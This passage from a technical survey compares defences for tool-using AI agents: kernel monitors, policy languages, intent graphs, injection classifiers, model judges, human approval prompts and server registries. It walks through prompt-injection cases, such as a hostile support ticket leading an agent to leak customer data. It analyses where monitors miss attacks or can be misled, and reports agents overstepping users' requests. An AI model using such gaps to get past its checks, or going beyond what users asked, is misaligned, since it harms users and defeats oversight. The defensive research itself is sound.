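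The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor. Many safety checks are libraries that run inside the agent's process with the agent's privileges. If the agent can run code in that process, it may be able to skip the check or change the result. Son therefore put the monitor in the kernel, but it could also run in a separate process or on a separate machine that the agent can't modify.

Meeting one of these two conditions can make the other harder to meet. Shi and colleagues offer their system either as a library inside the agent or as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. The proxy requires no changes to the agent, but it can't check calls to built-in tools that don't use MCP. The library can check those calls, but it runs closer to the code it is meant to restrict.

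The monitor has to refuse calls it doesn't recognise and calls it can't check because of a failure. Son's monitor denies every tool call if the model it uses for one of its checks is unavailable.

In *AEGIS*, Priya, Taylor and Araujo (2026) made the opposite choice and let calls to unknown tools go to the server unchecked. Their system, built at IBM Research, stops agents from overloading servers with requests. The same setting may be named `limit`, `maxResults` or `count` in different tools, so a language model reads the tool definitions in advance and translates the settings into a common vocabulary. An administrator can then write one limit for all of them. The system caches the translations and treats calls to any tool missing from the cache as "out of scope".

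AEGIS analyses new servers when an administrator registers them. But an MCP server can add a tool while the agent is running, and the cache identifies a tool by its server, name and parameters. If a server renamed a parameter, its limits would probably no longer apply until someone repeated the analysis. Under a rule that blocks unknown calls, the same change would break the tool, which is inconvenient but noticeable.

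The cache can also hold the wrong description of a tool. Priya and colleagues labelled 937 tools by hand and found 441 with settings that could exhaust a server's resources. The model identified about 86% of these, so roughly 63 would have had no limit.

Priya and colleagues tested AEGIS's enforcement on one tool of an image server they wrote themselves. Load tests suggested a limit of 10 images per request. When 200 simulated users each requested 1,000 images, 196 requests failed without AEGIS and none failed with it. AEGIS is designed to reject requests over the limit, so the 200 successes can't mean that every user received 1,000 images, and they don't explain what the users got instead. The server stayed available, which was the aim.

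### Rules written by administrators

People who know the work can write rules directly. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for this, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for the support agent might be:

```
rule @check_recipient
trigger send_email
check !is_account_address
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before the agent sends an email, the monitor checks whether the recipient is the account's address. If it isn't, the monitor asks the user. Someone has to write the code for `is_account_address`. Instead of asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have a language model reconsider the step.

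Wang and colleagues report that rules enforced by their system, AgentSpec, stopped over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code, and every hazardous action in their tests of household robots. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for the robots instead, 95.56% of the warnings were correct, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule applies, so the other 29% of hazardous actions would have gone ahead.

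Administrators can leave out rules they need, and they can also write rules that are too broad, because a fixed rule has to suit every task the agent might receive. The support agent seldom needs to email strangers, but an agent that also handles sales enquiries does so all day, and a recipient rule loose enough for sales won't protect support. Security staff can maintain a company-wide list of approved tools, but they can't write a new recipient rule for every ticket.

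### Rules that a model derives from the task

Progent uses a language model to write the rules for each task. The model drafts a policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outsiders. It can propose changes as the agent works, and a separate program checks whether each change would give the agent new powers.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a *narrowing* if

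A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing that P didn't already allow. Otherwise it is an *expansion*. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that P′ allows and P forbids. If no such call exists, Progent applies the change automatically. If one exists, the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement: between approvals, the agent's powers can only shrink.

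Suppose a support worker writes "Deal with ticket 812", and the first policy allows only reading the ticket. After the agent has read it, the model proposes to also allow an order lookup and an email to the account's address. This is an expansion, and so is a proposal to allow an email to the attacker if the hostile paragraph fools the model. The solver ensures that somebody has to approve both expansions, but it can't distinguish the legitimate one from the attack.

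*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. This criticism seems to concern an earlier version of Progent, which didn't have the solver. The revised version prevents silent loosening, as long as users don't approve everything.

In the main experiment, however, Progent approved everything. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Benign utility fell from 79.4% to 76.3%, a loss of about three of the 97 tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

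The 1.0% attack success rate therefore did not depend on anyone refusing an expansion. Most of the protection came from the initial policy. When Shi and colleagues allowed no changes to it, attack success was already down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, attack success fell to 0%. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would not have had to check them often.

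GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is easier to mislead than current models. Shi and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, and Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist injections. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, but there were far fewer successful attacks to prevent than with GPT-4o.

### Intent graphs

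*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, by Shavit (2026) of the security company Silverfort, provides a partial independent check of the idea, though not of Progent itself. In Shavit's design, a model also plans the task in advance, but the plan never changes afterwards. The model writes the plan from only the user's request and the tool list, so injected text can't enlarge it.

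The plan is a graph. Each node is a goal, with the tools that may serve it and a test of their arguments. An arrow from one node to another means that the first must be complete before the second can begin. For each call, ordinary code checks whether

- the tool appears anywhere in the plan,
- the steps that must come first are complete, and
- the arguments pass the node's test.

One smaller check looks for calls that would unlock administrative powers, and another looks for values copied from earlier suspicious calls. The first never stopped an attack in the tests. Depending on the problem, the code blocks the call or flags it for review.

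Shavit applied this to stored AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o and reports results for 76 tasks not used to tune the method. Attack success falls from 45.7% to 3.3% if an attack counts as stopped when any of its calls is flagged. But some attacks begin with a harmless lookup, so in the table an attack counts as stopped only if the check catches its first harmful step.

| Checks in use | Attack success | Honest tasks with a flag or block | Honest tasks with a block |
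|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools in the plan | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order (full method) | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The simplest check accounts for most of the attacks stopped. Also requiring steps to follow a set order stops a few more but nearly doubles the share of honest tasks with a blocked call. Exempting tools that only read the user's own data makes such blocking much less common and, on the security measure used, lets no more attacks through. However, Shavit introduced that measure after seeing how the exemption affected the results, and it would miss an attack that leaks data through reading alone.

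A reasoning model can review the remaining flags. It is given the request, the plan and the calls, but not the tools' outputs, so text in a document can't reach it directly. With lookups exempt, it cleared 22% to 25% of the flagged honest calls and none of the flagged harmful ones. An attacker could still try to influence it through a call's arguments, but Shavit didn't test this.

Like CaMeL and FIDES, the method works best with detailed requests. Shavit's planner may restrict an argument only when the user's request determines its value. "Deal with this ticket" doesn't name a recipient or an order, so a plan that included the email tool would let the agent email anyone, and the hostile call would probably pass the check.

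Because Shavit replayed old logs, nobody knows how the agents would have reacted to the blocks. They might have found another route to the attacker's goal, or another way to finish the user's task. In live runs of the same agent on the same tasks, the simpler tool filter, which Palumbo and colleagues also tested, cut attack success to 6.5%. The filter lowered benign utility in their comparison, but not in these runs, where it was 69.7% with the filter and 67.1% without it.

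Shavit also ran a live test with OpenAI's newer gpt-5.2. The undefended agent did not follow the injected text in any of 20 runs, so adding the defence could not have improved the result.

### Rules learned from observed behaviour

Software can also learn what an agent normally does and flag departures from it as suspicious. This avoids writing rules by hand, but it assumes that usual behavior is permitted and unusual behavior is not. A support agent sends emails all day, so an email containing a stolen address looks normal. A legitimate task looks suspicious if the agent hasn't done that kind of task before.

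Shavit built detectors from the tools an agent used, the variety of their arguments and the time between calls. In simulated working sessions, at a false-positive rate of 5%, they caught between 7.2% and 12.1% of injected calls. A check against the plan's tools and arguments caught 76.2%. The detectors did better when an intruder had taken over the account, which a check against the current request can't detect because the intruder writes the request. The best detector still caught only 24.2% of the intruder's calls.

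### What the rules blocked in a controlled comparison

Replacing the model with scripts makes it easier to see what the rules contribute. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) wrote scripts for 18 forbidden operations and 25 legitimate workflows, then ran them through five set-ups. The forbidden operations include using someone else's data reference, replaying an old approval, and writing without permission.

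| Set-up | Violations prevented, of 18 | Legitimate workflows completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection only | 0 | 25 |
| Basic checks, with every approval prompt accepted | 7 | 24 |
| Basic checks, with high-risk prompts declined | 14 | 14 |
| Full rules in one central program | 18 | 25 |
| Full rules split between a gateway and the server | 18 | 25 |

The basic checks refused one legitimate workflow, in which a user read a note that its owner had shared. The server checked only who owned the note. A support worker covering for a colleague would run into the same problem. Declining every high-risk prompt prevented more violations but refused 11 legitimate workflows, and three violations still succeeded. (One test in that row was inconclusive.)

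Under the full rules, a call needs a permission that matches the caller, the tool and the exact resource, and a person's approval can't replace a missing permission. Removing the permission match let six violations through, more than removing any other check. Liu designed the test cases around properties that both full systems enforce, so their perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The scores do suggest that the rules can work equally well in one program or split between two.

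Liu then ran live agents on 24 AgentDojo tasks. The rules let the agents read anything but make only the changes in the benchmark's own solution to each task. Four attacks on DeepSeek-v4-pro succeeded without the rules. When the rules were applied, the two systems blocked all ten calls that served an attacker's goal. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol made no such calls, with or without the rules.

In a follow-up, Liu tested three more current models on 24 new tasks, with attacks that a model revised if the first attempt failed. None of the agents attempted the attacker's goal in the 209 conclusive tests, even without rules. The rules still reduced task completion when there was no attack. Unrestricted agents completed 68 of 69 scored tasks, while agents in the two restricted setups completed 60 of 68 and 59 of 67.

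Across both live studies, the rules denied 241 changes. Liu found that 219 of them differed from the benchmark's solution in substance, such as a date or a title, rather than just in formatting, and that only one was clearly equivalent. But a user may accept a different title, so some of the 219 were probably legitimate. When Liu replayed each run up to its first denied change and let that change through, four attacks succeeded. Companies would not have the benchmark's solution, so they would have to write their rules from less information.

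### Harm spread over several calls

Suppose a registered customer opens a ticket telling the agent to check 500 consecutive order numbers and reply with the results. Every lookup satisfies the second rule, and the reply goes to the account's address. No single call breaks a rule, but the customer receives the status of 500 orders, nearly all belonging to other people.

To catch this, the monitor has to remember earlier calls. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, describe such a monitor as a security automaton:

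E = (Q, q₀, Λ, δ, γ)

Q is a finite set of states, q₀ is the starting state, and Λ is the set of possible actions. The transition function δ gives the next state for each state and action. The enforcement function γ allows the action, suppresses it, or replaces it with another action λ′.

The support agent is in state q₀ before it looks up an order, q₁ after it has looked up one, and q₂ after it has replied. The table omits reading the assigned ticket because that is always allowed and doesn't change the state.

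| State | Order lookup | Email to the account's address | Email to the courier | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | Allow, go to q₁ | Allow, go to q₂ | Suppress | Suppress |
| q₁ | Suppress | Allow, go to q₂ | Replace with a question to the support worker | Suppress |
| q₂ | Suppress | Suppress | Suppress | Suppress |

The monitor stays in its current state unless a cell names a new one. It allows the first of the 500 lookups and suppresses the other 499. It also suppresses the second lookup for an honest customer with two missing parcels. Raising the limit to five lookups would help that customer but would also let the thief look up four more orders.

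Acharya and Gupta, who have not built their system, also propose rules for pairs of tools, such as forbidding an email after a warehouse query. That rule would stop the original theft, but it would also stop the support agent from answering anyone about an order.

An automaton like this one records that the agent has read something secret, but not whether a later email contains it. Liu tested this gap on real MCP servers, using prescribed calls. One set-up checked each call separately. Another blocked writes to outside destinations for the rest of the session once the agent had read a secret. A third gave the agent a *handle* in place of the data, much like a variable in FIDES, and checked the data's label when the handle moved.

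| Prescribed sequence | Separate checks | Session limit | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a secret, send it to an outside web address | Leaks | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read a secret, send an unrelated note outside | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Read a secret, copy it to a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Send out a secret the agent already knows | Leaks | Blocked | Leaks |
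| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| Write to a file without permission | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

When each tool call was checked separately, the secret leaked because the agent was allowed both to read it and to write to the destination. The session limit stops the leak by refusing all similar calls, including legitimate ones. Handles have the best results here, but they work only when the model doesn't need to read the data, and a support agent has to read most of the data it works with.

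### How long the checks take

| Operation | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Intent-graph check of one call (Shavit) | 0.0057 ms |
| Rule checks and log entry for one call (Son) | 0.0113 ms |
| Split rules, added to a file copy of two calls (Liu) | 0.03 to 0.10 ms |
| Central rules, added to the same file copy (Liu) | 0.26 to 0.31 ms |
| A model's judgement of one call (Son) | 332 to 556 ms |
| Drafting an intent graph, once per task (Shavit) | 3,600 ms |
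| A reasoning model's review of one flagged call (Shavit) | 3,600 ms |

The measurements come from different machines and cover different work, so small differences mean little. But fixed rules are so much faster than language models that differences in measurement can't explain the gap. In Liu's live tests, gpt-6.1-sol typically took 4.6 seconds to answer one request, so even the slowest rule check in the table would add no noticeable delay.

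## Content scanning, anomaly detection and human approval

A fixed rule can check whether an email goes to the customer's registered address, but not whether an odd paragraph in a ticket is a clumsy complaint or an attack, or whether a reply reveals more than the customer needs to know. Answering those questions requires an estimate, which companies can get from four kinds of software or from a person.

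| Mechanism | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | The text of a call or a result | A list of matches, with their type and position |
| Injection classifier | Text from a tool, before the agent's model reads it | A score for how much the text resembles an injection |
| Model judge | The user's request and a proposed call | Allow or block, often with a reason |
| Behavioural baseline | Recent calls, and a record of earlier ones | A distance from normal behaviour |

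Errico and colleagues list this filtering under both sandboxing and policy enforcement, so a company that bought one scanner could claim to have covered part of both categories with a single defence.

### Patterns for secrets and personal data

Data loss prevention (DLP) is an older kind of office security software that scans traffic for sensitive material. Errico and colleagues propose using it to check everything that enters the agent and every tool response. It would look for personal data such as addresses and health records, for passwords and keys, and for company secrets such as the names of confidential projects.

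Pattern matching works best on data with a fixed format. Card numbers, for example, end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so a scanner can rule out most random strings of digits. About one random string in ten still passes, so data with many long order and tracking numbers can produce many false matches. Pattern matching works less well on names and business secrets, which have no fixed format.

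When a pattern matches, the software can redact the data, block the call, or let the call through and alert the security team. Errico and colleagues reserve the last option for low-sensitivity data. They don't report how accurate the detectors are or how much delay they add.

For the support agent, redaction is most useful when applied to the data it receives. The agent never needs card numbers to answer a question about a parcel, so the scanner can remove them from warehouse results before the model reads them. Instructions hidden in a ticket then can't make the agent send them out. Postal addresses are harder to protect because the agent regularly handles them for legitimate reasons. The scanner can detect an address in an email, but it can't tell from the match whether the recipient is allowed to have it.

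Scanners can also use patterns to detect injected instructions. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, a scanner they had built. One of its rule engines, which has 93 patterns, first undoes common disguises such as look-alike letters from other alphabets and Base64 encoding. It then looks for words such as "ignore" and "override" and for mentions of passwords or keys, and discounts weak signals when the text also contains words such as "debug" or "fix". The discount helps with honest requests from programmers, but it could also apply to attacks such as the hostile ticket in Errico and colleagues' example, which begins by offering to help debug the customer's issue.

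### Ten hostile calls among 100,000

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are hostile. A detector that catches 90% of the hostile calls and flags 1% of the harmless ones would catch 9 hostile calls a day and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile calls | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless calls | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

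The share of alerts that are real is

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%,

or about one in 112. The detector isn't faulty. Harmless calls outnumber hostile ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on them swamps the real alerts.

If the company blocks every flagged call, it stops nine attacks and about 1,000 legitimate calls. With ten calls per task and errors spread evenly, about 10% of tasks would have at least one call wrongly blocked (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If the company only sends alerts, and each takes two minutes to check, the security team needs more than 33 hours a day to check them, and by then the stolen data has gone. A wrong redaction often does less harm than a wrong block or a late alert, because the agent carries on without one field. But redaction works only when the scanner can identify the text to remove, and a wrongly redacted address still stops a parcel from arriving.

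For half the alerts to be real at the same detection rate, the detector could flag only about one harmless call in 11,000, a false-positive rate of 0.009%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş collected headline rates for three other MCP defences. The lowest was 0.9%, about a hundred times higher, for one system at a strict setting, and the highest was 29.41%, for another system running on one of the weaker models. At other settings, the first system's rate ranged from 0.5% to 38.9%, and from 0.0% to 8.2% on a separate set of harmless examples.

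Published false-positive rates also depend on what counts as a flag. CASCADE can allow a request, deny it or refer it to a person. In one run, its false-positive rate was 11.70% if referrals counted as flags and 1.51% if only denials did. CASCADE referred 68.5% of all requests in that run, but most of them were hostile, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer referrals. The two rates still imply that it referred about 10% of harmless requests. In the example, that would be 10,000 referrals a day.

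Even those rates may make detection look more accurate than it is. About two thirds of the test records consisted of a text inside one of five standard wrappers, and the wrapper alone revealed whether the record was hostile. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found a false-positive rate of 3.2% for texts with wrappers and 21.2% for the same texts without them.

### Classifiers trained on injected text

An injection classifier is a small language model trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. It scores each tool result before the agent reads it, and the software withholds results that score above a threshold. Classifiers are popular because a company can add one without changing the agent.

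In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the kind of text an agent reads. Liu ran AgentDojo's own solutions to its 97 tasks without a model, which produced 339 tool results that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and labelled a result as injected if it had changed. The test also used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code with instructions planted in them.

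| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
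| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The first two columns of figures use each classifier's default threshold. For the other three, Liu adjusted the threshold until the classifier flagged 1% of the harmless text in that collection.

PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. This kind of false alarm probably explains why utility fell so far when AutoDojo put PIGuard in front of a newer agent. PIGuard was still the best of the fifteen on BIPIA, where an earlier comparison had judged it effective.

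PIGuard's training data explains the contrast, since it includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs. It also includes 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose text was in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on the same wording didn't help when the surrounding text was different. Horizon-Labs trained its classifier on agent-style inputs, and Liu found no overlap with the test attacks in the training sources checked.

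Classifiers vary widely in quality, and a company can't choose one from a benchmark table without testing it on its own agent's tool results. Accuracy also depends on how those results are presented to the classifier. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's tool results, so that PIGuard read only the values, reduced PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed how many attacks it caught at the default threshold.

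Even the best result is uncertain, because a classifier that flags none of 339 harmless results could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 0.9%. On τ-bench, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of 1,533 harmless results, which would mean 700 false alarms a day at the company's volume. Liu used only fixed attacks from public benchmarks, so an attacker who adapts to the classifier would succeed more often.

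### Four built-in defences on AgentDojo

AgentDojo comes with four simple defences. Palumbo and colleagues also tested two of them, the repeated request and the tool filter. The other two are an injection classifier and spotlighting, which puts markers around tool results to show the model that they are data.

Shavit recomputed the results for all four from AgentDojo's published logs, on the same 76 tasks used for the intent-graph tests.

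| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Spotlighting | 40.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeated request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Injection classifier | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The classifier and the tool filter stopped about the same number of attacks, given the uncertainty in the figures. But the classifier reduced the agent's benign utility by 25 percentage points, while the filter had no measurable effect on it. The filter doesn't need to detect hostile text, so it can't wrongly flag a password confirmation as an attack. However, it can't stop the hostile ticket, which uses the same tools as legitimate work.

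The agent in these runs was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is much easier to mislead than current models. The larger published tests on 2026 models come from the makers of coding agents, and are mostly about models used as judges.

### A language model as the judge

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a model to judge proposed actions instead of showing the user a permission prompt.

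1. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review.
2. For most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, the judge answers yes or no in a single word. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the first answer is to block, the judge looks at the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to the user.

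The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the judge to approve a bad action, and removes tool results so that instructions in a hostile document can't reach the judge directly. For example, if an instruction in a file leads the agent to try to post its passwords to a website, the judge can detect that the user didn't ask for this without reading the file. However, the judge can't check facts. If the agent cancels job 123, the judge can't determine whether the number came from a real query or the agent made it up.

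A separate classifier scans the tool results. If it detects a possible injection, it adds a warning for the agent and lets the text through, so a false alarm doesn't end the task.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. At 100,000 calls a day, it would cut the number of wrongly blocked calls from 8,500 to 400, and after a wrong block the agent usually only has to retry. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

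Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague request as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. "Deal with this ticket" could be misread in the same way.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, which reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

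In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of injection. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses minor. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions users want, but agreeing with users is a weak test of safety if they weren't paying attention. Testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

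Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results from tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in July 2026.

| Model | Attack success without a judge | Attack success with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
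| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, so their perfect score is almost no evidence that the judge works. The OpenAI figures are better evidence that a judge helps, since Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Comparing the companies on this test calls for some caution, because Anthropic paid for and published it, it used neither company's own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

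### Comparison with past behaviour

An anomaly detector looks for unusual behavior, so it needs no definition of an attack. Errico and colleagues suggest recording which tools each user and role normally uses, in what order, at what hours and on how much data. The software then raises an alert for a sudden jump in volume, late-night activity or repeated login failures.

Shavit's detectors are one way to turn this into a number. They summarise an agent's last 20 calls as a list of measurements, φ, such as the share of calls that went to each tool. From earlier behaviour they calculate the average, μ, and a table, Σ, of how the measurements usually vary together. The distance from normal is

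D(φ) = √((φ − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − μ)).

A deviation counts for more if that measurement is usually steady. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable when there is little data.

The detectors missed most injected calls even at a false-positive rate of 5%, which would mean 5,000 false alarms a day for the company. They also need time to learn. One version built its baseline within each session and couldn't score any calls before the 20th. In sessions of about 20 calls, it was active for only 10% of them and performed little better than chance.

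The original ticket attack is unusually easy to detect against a baseline of normal behavior, because an agent that normally fetches one order at a time suddenly fetches the whole customer table. Even a crude measure of volume would pick this up. But a fixed row limit would catch it too, and would stop the query instead of raising an alert.

### What a person sees at the prompt

Human approval works like a judge model, except that a person makes the decision. The host shows the person the proposed action and waits for a response. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex users can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

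Approval prompts usually show a command rather than its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports the study analysed. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain enough (some reports involved both).

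An email is easier to judge than a script, since the support worker can read the recipient and the text. But to notice a theft, a busy worker has to remember or look up which address belongs to which customer. This takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful person approves 99.9% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they do object when the question seems worth their time.

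In a more informative experiment by Anthropic, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers refused 143 of them (13.6%), while auto mode's judge blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic had a product decision to defend. Even so, a 13.6% refusal rate is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may be because the testers who clicked through prompts fastest would reach 50 first. But it fits older research on permission prompts,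 cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings.

Related evidence comes from code review, where people have more time and more to read. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code submissions from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period. The agents may have improved, which would make some of the relaxation reasonable, but the study had no measure of code quality.

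Many people stop answering approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

Frequent approval prompts therefore make human review less effective. Human approval is more useful if fixed rules and sandboxes handle routine actions and people see only the few with serious consequences, along with the facts they need to judge them. For the support agent, a useful approval prompt would show that the recipient's address is not on the customer's account. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

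### The hostile email in several versions

The table shows which versions of the theft each mechanism could detect. The entries are judgements based on how the mechanisms work, not test results.

| Version | Patterns in the outgoing email | Classifier reading the ticket | Judge reading the request and calls | Baseline | Attentive person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer table sent to a stranger; the ticket openly gives the agent orders | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely, from the volume | Likely |
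| Same table; the ticket reads like a normal request for help | Likely | Doubtful | Likely | Likely, from the volume | Likely |
| Same table, sent as a compressed file | Only if the scanner unpacks it | Depends on the wording | Likely | Likely, from the volume | Likely, from the recipient |
| One customer's address sent to a stranger | Matches, but so do honest replies | Depends on the wording | Possible | Unlikely | Possible, if they check the recipient |
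| Honest reply that the altered Postmark server secretly copies | No | No | No | No | No |

Large thefts leave signs that every mechanism could detect. The theft of a single customer's address by email is much harder to detect because the email looks like hundreds of others the agent sends each week. A judge or a person could catch it only by noticing that nobody asked for the customer's details to go to that recipient, which is hard to tell when the request is as vague as "Deal with this ticket".

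The altered Postmark server escapes all of them, because it adds the extra recipient after these checks have finished.

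## Central governance through approved registries and gateways

The altered Postmark server could copy a company's email only because someone there had installed it. Errico and colleagues point out that developers usually review a traditional API's security before connecting it, whereas any worker can install an MCP server, often without the expertise to judge it. Central governance moves the decision about whether to install a server, and several related decisions, from the worker to the organisation.

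| Decision | Left to the support worker | Under central governance |
|---|---|---|
| Which email server to install | Whatever turns up on a public package site | One that the company has approved |
| Which version | Usually the newest | The one that reviewers examined |
| Which tools | Everything the server offers | Sending email, but not deleting it |
| Which roles | Anyone who installs the server | Support and sales staff |
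| Who holds the mail provider's key | Each worker, in a file on a laptop | A central credential store or gateway |

The company records these decisions in a private registry, which lists the servers it has approved. It can enforce many of the decisions through a gateway between agents and servers.

### From submission to approval

Microsoft has described how it vets MCP servers for its own staff. If the support company used that process for its email server and added a signature, the steps would be roughly as follows.

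1. **Submission.** The server's owner declares what each tool does, which data it touches, how callers log in, where the server runs and who answers when it breaks.
2. **Code and dependency review.** Reviewers compare the server with the declaration and look for passwords in the code. They also require a software bill of materials, a list of all the outside components in the server, and check that those components are up to date.
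3. **Scanning and testing.** Testers connect to the server as an agent would and save a copy of its tool descriptions. They probe for injected instructions and check that the server contacts only approved hosts.
4. **Signing and pinning.** A reviewer signs the approved package, so that other machines can confirm they have the same one. The registry entry then fixes the approved version.
5. **Repeat review.** If the tool descriptions change, the server goes back to the reviewers.

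Microsoft describes parts of its process as goals, such as automatically pausing high-risk actions when a tool's description changes and resuming them after a new review. It says reviews have become faster and the number of unapproved servers is falling, but gives no figures for either.

### Pinning a local package

A version number is a weak pin because it is only a label, and on some package sites a publisher can attach the same label to different files later. A hash of the files is much stronger. MCP Registry's *package types* allows publishers to identify a container image by a tag, such as a version number, or by a digest, which is a hash of its contents:

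```
docker.io/example/email-server:1.0.0
docker.io/example/email-server@sha256:<hash of the approved image>
```

If the company had pinned the Postmark server before September 2025, its laptops would have kept running the unaltered version. The code that added blind copies would have reached them only if a reviewer had approved the new version, and the reviewer could have compared it with the old code.

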